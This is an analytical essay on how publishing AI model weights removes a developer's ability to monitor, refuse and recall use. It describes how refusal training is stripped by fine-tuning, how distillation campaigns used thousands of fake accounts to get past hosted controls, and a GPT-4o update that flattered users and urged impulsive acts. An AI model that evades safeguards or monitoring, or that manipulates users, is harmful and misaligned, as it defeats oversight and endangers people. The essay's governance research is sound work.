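# Open-weight AI models and the loss of oversight after release

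## What open weights are and where AI use can be checked

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and with the model's code they are enough to run it. With most of the best-known AI products, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company hosting the model can monitor how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter the model without telling the company. Some AI policy researchers conclude that oversight has to come earlier, at the training of models and at the companies that train them. Whether they are right depends on how much oversight a company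 loses by publishing the weights and who else can still monitor use.

### Weights and inference

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares weights to dials. During training, an algorithm turns billions or trillions of them until the system can predict text and eventually write it. The final settings can be saved in a file. Llama 3.1 405B, a model the American company Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 8-bit precision each weight takes up one byte, so the model needs 405 gigabytes of memory, or 810 at 16-bit precision.

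Running a trained model on an input is called inference. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the weights layer by layer, picks a likely next fragment of text, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps requires a connection to the developer.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run, while training one often takes thousands. Some models can run on fewer. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Llama 3.1 405B runs on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000, not counting servers. They also noted that a small version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs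 on a personal computer. DeepSeek made it by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A government would therefore find it harder to locate a copy in use, which may be on a laptop, than a training run, which takes an industrial building.

### Why open-weight is not open source

Newspapers and governments often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that puts few conditions on people who use or change it. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with Llama. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable releases, and none came with the account of training data asked for by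 the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the best-known definition of open source. A few projects release more. One example, from AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, is OLMo, whose developer, AI2, publishes the data, training code and evaluation methods along with the weights.

The missing data matters a great deal to anyone auditing a model for bias or copyright, but it doesn't affect whether the developer can recall the model, because running a copy takes only the weights and a little code.

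Licences also matter less than one might expect. In July 2025, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, attached a condition to its K2 model that required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Such a condition can bind a large company with a legal department, but it is hard to see how Moonshot would enforce any condition against a person running a copy in private.

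### From internal use to free download

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. The table follows the scale in Bengio and colleagues' report, with one row added for gated download, in which the developer gives the weights only to people it has approved.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
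| Hosted application | Developer | Send requests through one product | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Developer | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Developer | Also order further training that adapts the model | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Gated download | Developer and approved recipients | Run and alter a copy, if approved | Release to selected researchers |
| Free download | Anyone | Run, alter and pass on a copy | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
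| Free download with data and code | Anyone | Also repeat or change the training | OLMo (AI2) |

The big step is making a model free to download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, repeats a list of the resulting changes from earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. More people get access to the model, and they can customise it more deeply and adapt and run it on their own machines. The developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use. All of these changes happen because the user now holds the file.

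Gated download is a weak compromise. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that people who receive information can pass it on, and that the giver cannot take it back. Withholding part of a model does not help much either. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. Some users then could not use it at all, while others found substitute code online and had the complete system. Shevlane argues that when a technology has both good and bad uses, no amount of disclosure enables only the good ones.

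### The chain of checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point at which some party can observe or refuse a use of AI. (Engineers use the same word for a saved copy of a half-trained model, an unrelated sense.) Between the factory that makes the chips and the person who types a question there are eight such points, in this order:

1. A chip maker can record who buys its processors and can refuse a sale.
2. A data centre's operator can see which customers rent how many chips and for how long, and can end a rental.
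3. A developer can test what its model is able to do before anyone outside has it, and can decline to train or finish a model that looks dangerous.
4. At the release decision, the developer's management, or a regulator with authority over it, can refuse to let the weights out.
5. A model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes model files, can see what people upload and can take a file down.
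6. An inference host, a company that runs models (often other developers' open-weight models) for paying customers, can inspect the requests that arrive and turn a customer away.
7. The maker of an application can see what its users ask for and can limit the product to a narrow task.
8. A user who runs a copy on a private machine is the only person who can observe that use or refrain from it.

Everything up to and including the release decision is upstream, and everything after it is downstream. Data centres are both, because developers rent chips there to train models and other people rent them to run models.

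A few companies dominate the upstream end of the chain. According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. There may be millions of users at the downstream end.

With a hosted model, one company often controls several checkpoints. OpenAI trains GPT-5, decides how to release it, runs it and makes the ChatGPT application, so a request missed by one control can still be caught by another. Open weights separate these checkpoints. A person who downloads a model and runs it at home deals with a hub once and then with nobody. If they run it on rented chips instead, a data centre operator is also involved, but it can see little of what the model is doing. Sastry and colleagues note that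 a workload appears at the chip level only as a sequence of very low-level instructions, and that closer inspection could expose customers' private data.

### Visibility, excludability and revocability

A party can have three powers at a checkpoint. Visibility is the ability to learn who uses a model and for what. Excludability is the ability to deny a particular person or use access to the model. Revocability is the ability to withdraw access that someone already has.

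A developer may be able to choose who gets a model without being able to see how they use it or withdraw it later. If it sends weights to fifty approved laboratories, it excludes everyone else, at least at first, but it cannot see what the laboratories do with their copies or get the copies back. With hosted access, the developer can do all three for as long as it runs the server, because each request needs its cooperation.

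Much of this vocabulary comes from the paper by Sastry and colleagues, who apply it to computing power, or "compute". They call compute detectable, because large clusters of chips fill big buildings and draw a lot of electricity; excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it; and quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their speed measured. The fourth property they list is a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute high on all four properties, but rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. The medium rating seems fair as an average, since a developer can keep people from using a model while its weights are secret but can exclude almost nobody once they are public.

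"Visibility" in the same paper is broader than the definition above, covering a government's ability to understand who develops and deploys advanced AI as well as who uses it. This matters for the argument about moving upstream because a regulator could know about every large training run and still know nothing about what people do with the finished models.

The idea of revocable access goes back to Shevlane, who was writing when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example of a language model behind an API. His term "structured access" describes letting people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, while modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Shevlane thought developers could try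 both kinds of control on software that runs on a customer's own machine, with licence keys that expire or with encrypted weights, but he expected this to be an "uphill struggle".

### The releases that drove the debate

The argument about open weights would have stayed academic if the models had stayed weak. A handful of releases changed that.

- **2024:** Meta published Llama 3 and then Llama 3.1. In early 2025 Solaiman and colleagues found the 405-billion-weight version among the highest-scoring open-weight models on HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard.
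- **January 2025:** DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model, on a number of benchmarks.
- **2025:** The Chinese company Alibaba kept publishing its Qwen models, and by August one of them was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
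- **July 2026:** Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights it was the largest open-weight model in the world, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026).

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. By September Mozilla was citing a figure from the research institute Epoch AI that put the average lag at about four months.

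Kimi K3 is the most instructive of these cases because Moonshot offered it only as a hosted model for eleven days before releasing the weights on 27 July. During that time, Moonshot could refuse users. Scientific American reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had outrun its supply of chips. That decision was commercial, but a safety team would use the same power to refuse users. After the weights were released, Moonshot could no longer keep K3 from anyone with enough hardware to run it. Raymond (2026) reports in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?* that other people soon posted compressed versions on Hugging Face.

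However, Raymond estimated that running K3 at a useful speed takes 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips and an outlay of 100 to 200 million yen, which rules out individuals and leaves companies and research institutes. Most people who want K3 will therefore go through an inference host, where their use can be checked. They could avoid that check by running a smaller model themselves, but they won't be able to do the same with K3 until chips get cheaper or someone distils it into something smaller.

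### The argument for moving upstream

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why rules about the deployment of AI would not be enough to prevent the most severe harms. First, nobody can reliably find every copy of a model, because a copy runs on little hardware and spreads easily, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Second, a small deployment can do great damage. For example, if someone uses a model to design a pathogen, the design can spread far beyond the computer that produced it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must also regulate development, and that compute is probably the most practical thing to track.

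The word "also" deserves attention. They expect rules on deployment to be part of any system of regulation, and they concede that governing compute works less well against small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available. The claim that oversight should *move* upstream is stronger than theirs, and open-weight models are what seem to force it. Spelled out, it has six premises, and it needs all of them:

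1. Oversight of hosted models depends on visibility and excludability.
2. Publishing the weights removes both.
3. Safeguards inside the weights cannot replace visibility and excludability.
4. The intermediaries that remain after publication, such as model hubs, inference hosts and data centres, cannot replace them.
5. The risk that publication adds, beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools, is large enough to matter.
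6. Upstream control, over training compute and over developers, can do the job that oversight of hosted models did.

Therefore, the governance of AI should move upstream.

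## What a hosting provider can see and refuse, and what publication removes

The first two premises in the argument for moving upstream are that oversight of hosted models depends on the provider's ability to see how they are used and to refuse access, and that publishing the weights removes both abilities. One way to test these premises is to follow a request through a hosted service, then send the same request to a downloaded copy and see which controls remain.

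### One request through a hosted service

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a provider handles requests for a hosted model to find a flaw in a company's software and write code that exploits it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published it after a dispute with the US government over one of those models.

The user first needs an account. The provider can ask for a name, a payment card or an identity document, and it can turn people away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) mentions "know your customer" checks, an idea borrowed from banking, among the things a developer can do when it controls the API. The account also lets the provider connect each request with a customer, or at least with the name the customer gave. A rate limit caps how many requests the account may send in a given period.

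Next, a classifier, which is a smaller AI system, checks whether the request is dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as looking for security flaws, which defenders do every day, and some that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This gives the provider a finer kind of excludability, because it can refuse a particular use and still serve the user.

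If the request gets through, the model may still decline it, as its developer trained it to, and classifiers also check the answer. The provider also keeps records. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company holds Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Investigators can search these records for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal, which gives the provider visibility. If they find abuse, the provider can suspend the account, replace the model with a corrected version or retire it, all of which are forms of revocation.

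Toh and Jain (2026) list much the same controls in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and point out that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy.

| Step | What the provider of a hosted model can do | Power it supplies | What happens with a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and identity check | Ask who the user is and refuse them | Excludability, some visibility | The user needs no account to run it |
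| Rate limit | Cap the number of requests | Excludability | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Input and output filters | Block a dangerous request or answer | Excludability, some visibility | The user can switch filters off or never install them |
| Usage log | Keep requests and answers for later study | Visibility | Any log belongs to the user |
| Abuse investigation | Compare requests across time and accounts | Visibility | The developer learns only what comes out in public |
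| Suspension | Close the account | Revocability | The copy keeps running |
| Model update | Replace the model for everyone at once | Revocability | Each user decides whether to switch |
| Retirement | Turn the model off | Revocability | The copy keeps running |

A developer can publish filters along with its weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing. An honest company building a product may well keep them, but anyone who has the model can easily disable them, so they only restrain people who choose to leave them on. Labels on AI-generated text and images have the same weakness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a hosting company can add a watermark or a metadata tag to everything its model produces, whereas a person running a copy can leave it out. That weakens oversight even after misuse has happened, because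 investigators have more trouble tracing a forged video or a phishing email to its source.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, shows how much the power to replace a model matters. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April, and ChatGPT users returned to an earlier version without having to do anything.

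In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. If a similar fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, ask people to switch, and ask Hugging Face to take down the old files, but none of this would change the copies people already had. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged this from the start, warning that determined attackers could retrain the models after release and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the models, which made those people responsible for filters, logs and account checks.

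Open weights do have one advantage over hosting for careful users. The central control that let OpenAI withdraw the faulty version of GPT-4o had also let it give that version to ChatGPT's users. A hospital that runs its own copy of gpt-oss-120b can test a new version before adopting it, and can keep the old one if the new one is worse. But this doesn't stop a user who prefers the faulty version because of its fault.

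### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o to correct its own mistake. When a government made a company withdraw a model in June 2026, the result was much messier.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive legally required a licence for any export of the models to a foreign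 person, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

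This case clearly shows that access to a hosted model can be revoked. After a single letter to the company, customers around the world lost the model almost overnight, and the company said hundreds of millions of people were affected. A letter to Moonshot could not do the same to Kimi K3 now that its weights are public.

It was also a very blunt use of the power. The Commerce Department wanted to exclude foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic did not know which users were foreign. A provider can only exclude people as precisely as it can identify them. Even with perfect identification, the order would have been awkward because it locked many engineers out of models they had built. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent,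 though some of those people will be US citizens.

Whether the danger justified the recall is disputed. The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. One of these was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department could not shut down through a letter to Anthropic. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but if it is right, the recall denied attackers very little. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law, and complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

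Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the shutdown pushed customers towards open weights. The Chinese company Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised it as something any business could download and run regardless of borders. They treat the release as a response to the order, which seems overstated. Z.ai must have finished training the model before 12 June, so the order could have affected little more than the timing and the advertising. Still, the advertising made sense, because a customer who has just seen a hosted model shut down has a good reason to want one that nobody can take away.

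### Licences after release

The Commerce Department's order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers, but it is less clear that the department had the authority to give it. Export law developed to control things that cross borders, and as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a hosted model's weights never leave the United States. Only the ability to use the model does. Reddie also finds it ironic that open-weight models, which do cross borders, have so far escaped such restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. So in June 2026 the government had full practical control of a hosted model but a doubtful legal claim over it. It would probably have a stronger legal claim over published weights, but little practical ability to enforce it.

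A developer that publishes weights can forbid certain uses in its licence, which still binds people after they download the file. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, together with a usage policy. Meta went further with Llama and explicitly prohibited military use. According to reports in 2024, Llama models were nevertheless used for Chinese military purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls this episode alleged and cites it as evidence that developers often cannot enforce their licences.

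Meta's licence banned the use throughout but did not prevent it. To enforce the ban, Meta would have to discover the use, identify who was responsible and persuade a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institution to act. Even if Meta won, the defendant would still have the file. A hosting company, by contrast, can close an account the same day it discovers a forbidden use.

The large companies that a licence can bind are, unfortunately, also the users most likely to have obeyed the rules anyway.

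### Fake accounts

The main objection to the first premise is that hosted controls, which the comparison has so far assumed to work, often fail. If determined people can get whatever they want from a hosted model, publishing its weights removes less oversight than the table indicates.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). On 23 February the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on its answers. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They mostly targeted Claude's coding, use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

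Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories got round this by buying access from proxy services, which resell American models through large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another. Spreading requests across accounts defeats a rate limit because each account makes fewer of them. The totals come to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look strange for a busy programmer.

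Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other firms had seen. It claims that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The post describes these methods but doesn't include the records behind them, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. When TechInformed covered the accusation, none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered requests for comment.

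If Anthropic's account is accurate, it failed badly at excluding companies it refuses to serve, since they held millions of exchanges with its model. It was better at detecting them. It found the campaigns, named the companies and caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. If the companies had been running a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no exchanges to examine. Revoking access came too late to undo the damage, because the companies could keep the answers they had already saved.

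However, Anthropic found these campaigns largely because they were so big. Its example of a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Somebody who needs only a handful of answers, for instance about how to make a weapon, leaves no such pattern. To stop that person, the provider depends on its classifiers catching the individual request, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely proof against jailbreaks. A host can still repair the gaps that people find. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests.

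### The accusation about Kimi K3

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported a second accusation in the summer, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3: the Trump administration said Moonshot had used distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but distinguished it from covert distillation on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

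The claim is plausible but unproven. None of the official statements that Axios quoted included evidence. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on its systems. There was also little time for copying. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so it had been available for only about eighteen days when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That may have been enough, since Anthropic says MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A joint British and American government evaluation found K3's cyber capabilities well below those of other frontier models, which is consistent with either no copying or partial copying.

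Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats the administration's language about Chinese models as a trade argument, and Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation. A trade motive would not show that the administration is wrong about the facts.

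If the accusation is true, some of Fable 5's capabilities were copied through fake accounts into K3, which anyone can now download. That would show a limit of hosted oversight, because Anthropic can withdraw Fable 5 at any time but could not remove those capabilities from K3.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. The theft would leave the developer in much the same position as if it had published the weights. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats theft and publication together because in both cases the developer can no longer shut down systems that other people build on the weights.

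Every control in the table therefore depends on keeping one file secret. Publishing that file gives everyone access to the model. Theft might give access to only one government or criminal group, because a thief has reasons not to share the file.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

Monitoring also reduces privacy for people who have done nothing wrong. To detect misuse, a provider has to keep and examine what its customers type, including medical questions, legal strategy and unreleased software. Anthropic admits that its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 "carries real costs for us with customers". When it released the next version in September, it added new privacy safeguards for business users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

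The techniques that trace a fake account to a laboratory in Beijing would work just as well on a journalist or a dissident. Providers may also share what they find, and Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the government. Reddie worries more broadly about private companies with strong commercial interests watching their users, judging their intentions and deciding who may use an important technology.

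Some users choose an open-weight model because an AI company cannot see how they use it. Tse and colleagues list as one benefit of open weights that an organisation can run a model on its own premises when sensitive data must not leave them. A hospital that does this is not overseen by an AI company, but it is still subject to medical and data protection law, and probably to more scrutiny than the AI company could offer. An unmonitored copy is therefore not always a loss to public safety.

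### How much oversight publication removes

The first premise, that oversight of hosted models rests on visibility and excludability, is true but incomplete. Both powers are patchy. In June, Anthropic could not see users' nationality, and fake accounts got past its ban on Chinese customers. Tse and colleagues add that even companies serving models through an API see little of what people eventually do with the results. The premise also leaves out revocability, which seems to be the strongest of the three powers. OpenAI and Anthropic could not stop every bad use of their models, but they could change or withdraw the models within days.

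The second premise is true of the developer only for copies it does not host. Moonshot can still monitor and refuse people who use K3 through its own service, but not those who run copies elsewhere. If a copy runs on an inference host, that company can carry out most of the steps in the table, so oversight may pass to another firm, but it disappears if the copy runs on a private machine.

How much this matters depends on who is using the model. A large company or a government that can organise thousands of fake accounts can already make considerable use of hosted models, so publication mainly saves it trouble and the risk of discovery. A small group without those resources gains more, provided it can afford to run the model. In both cases, the developer has to discover any danger before release, because it cannot withdraw a published model as it could a hosted one.

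## Fine-tuning and whether safeguards can be built into the weights

A developer that can no longer monitor or recall its model might still build safeguards into the weights. Monitoring would matter less if the model refused dangerous requests no matter who ran it, or if it lacked dangerous knowledge. The third premise in the argument for moving upstream is that such safeguards cannot replace visibility and excludability. The main reason to believe this premise is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data.

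### How fine-tuning works

During training, software compares a language model's guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text with the real one, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real token more likely. Engineers call each adjustment a step. The first and longest stage, pretraining, repeats this process over an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and repeats the process over a much smaller set of examples. A law firm could fine-tune a model on ten thousand of its own contracts, and the model would begin to draft in the firm's style while keeping nearly everything it learned in pretraining.

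Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and later fine-tuned them on about 305 million. A token takes roughly the same amount of computation in either stage, so the fine-tuning used about 1/1,800 of the training compute. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The run was unusually long because the researchers were trying to break their own models' safeguards, and it went further than any earlier test they compared it with.

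Bigger models cost more to fine-tune. Tse and colleagues think that malicious fine-tuning of the largest open-weight models is mostly limited to well-resourced groups, because it requires so much compute and expertise. But if one such group publishes its altered model, anyone can download it.

Most fine-tuning is harmless, and much of it is why people want open weights. Tse and colleagues mention adapting models to languages with few speakers, to regional needs and to specialised professional work that large developers might not bother with. Lawmakers have to decide who counts as the provider of the altered model, but few people would want them to ban fine-tuning.

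### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

A developer can add safeguards in three ways. It can run a filter outside the model, which anyone who has the weights can leave off. It can train the model to refuse, by fine-tuning it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Or it can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes safety fine-tuning as often acting like a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Undoing refusal training is therefore faster than teaching a model knowledge it never had.

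OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show that refusals can hide a model's capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's results on a set of long questions about how to create biological threats. The version OpenAI intended to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than experts, who scored about 20 per cent. Some of the gain came from the extra training, so the test doesn't show exactly how much the refusals had hidden.

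### How long refusals last

The Financial Times and an AI safety group called Alice tested how easily people can remove a model's refusals, and The Irish Times reported the results in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (May 2026). Using free software and no specialist hardware, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

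The creator of the software told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and had downloaded those models 13 million times. These are his own figures, and one person may download many files. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, some of them available on model hubs. The software's creator said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If he is right, Google's refusal training only briefly delayed a motivated expert, and after that it could stop only people who did not look for the altered version.

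A model that answers a dangerous question may answer it badly, and toxicology textbooks also give lethal doses. The newspaper's tests are therefore much better evidence of how quickly refusals disappear than of how much harm follows.

People can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets has eroded models' safety training. A shop that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products could end up with a chatbot that helps with requests the original would have declined, and might not find out unless it repeated the safety tests.

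### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have spent several years trying to make refusals harder to undo. One approach simulates the attack during training by repeatedly fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers and adjusting the weights so that this fine-tuning has less effect. Another, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing and it can't produce a useful answer even when it doesn't refuse.

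According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers on new defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred steps. Each team that developed a defence chose its own attacks and measure of success, and it is easy to prepare a model for attacks one has already thought of, so the gap need not mean that anyone was dishonest.

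Hossain and colleagues tried to settle the matter by testing the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with different defences built in. They used the defended weights published by the defences' inventors, so faulty reconstruction cannot explain the results. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings, as a determined attacker might, and kept the most harmful outcome.

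A grading system scored each altered model from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This matters because a damaged model may agree to every request but give useless answers. When the researchers dropped the condition, some models looked very harmful but may no longer have been able to give practical help. Even with it in place, all 21 models, including the five defended ones, scored above 0.74, each under its worst attack.

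This is strong evidence against the current defences, although Hossain and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case, and the five defended models were small, with 8 billion weights each. A defence that makes an attacker search through many settings also slows the attack. But software can do the searching, and anyone who finds a setting that works can share it or the finished model.

Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that intervene during fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards, need somebody in control of the fine-tuning. Such defences suit a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, but they don't help a developer that publishes weights. That developer has to finish its defence before the release, and attackers then have unlimited time to defeat it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model,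 so a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

An attacker should have much more trouble with a model that never learned the dangerous material, because they must supply it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text related to biological threats before pretraining.

Their filter worked in two stages. The first let through any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, which another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90 per cent of documents passed. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to discard. It used an estimated 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model did. The researchers also trained a model with a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list had caught, about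 8 per cent of the documents used in pretraining.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They first had to clean up the test, because a model could score 46 per cent on the original just by picking the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of the two cleaned-up versions, which never showed a model the possible answers side by side. Their scores on general tests, including school and college biology, did not noticeably fall.

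The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the subject the researchers had removed, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, whereas fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and included the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking was a better defence here because it disrupts a model's use of the information as well as its memory of it, and filtering and circuit breaking complemented each other. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

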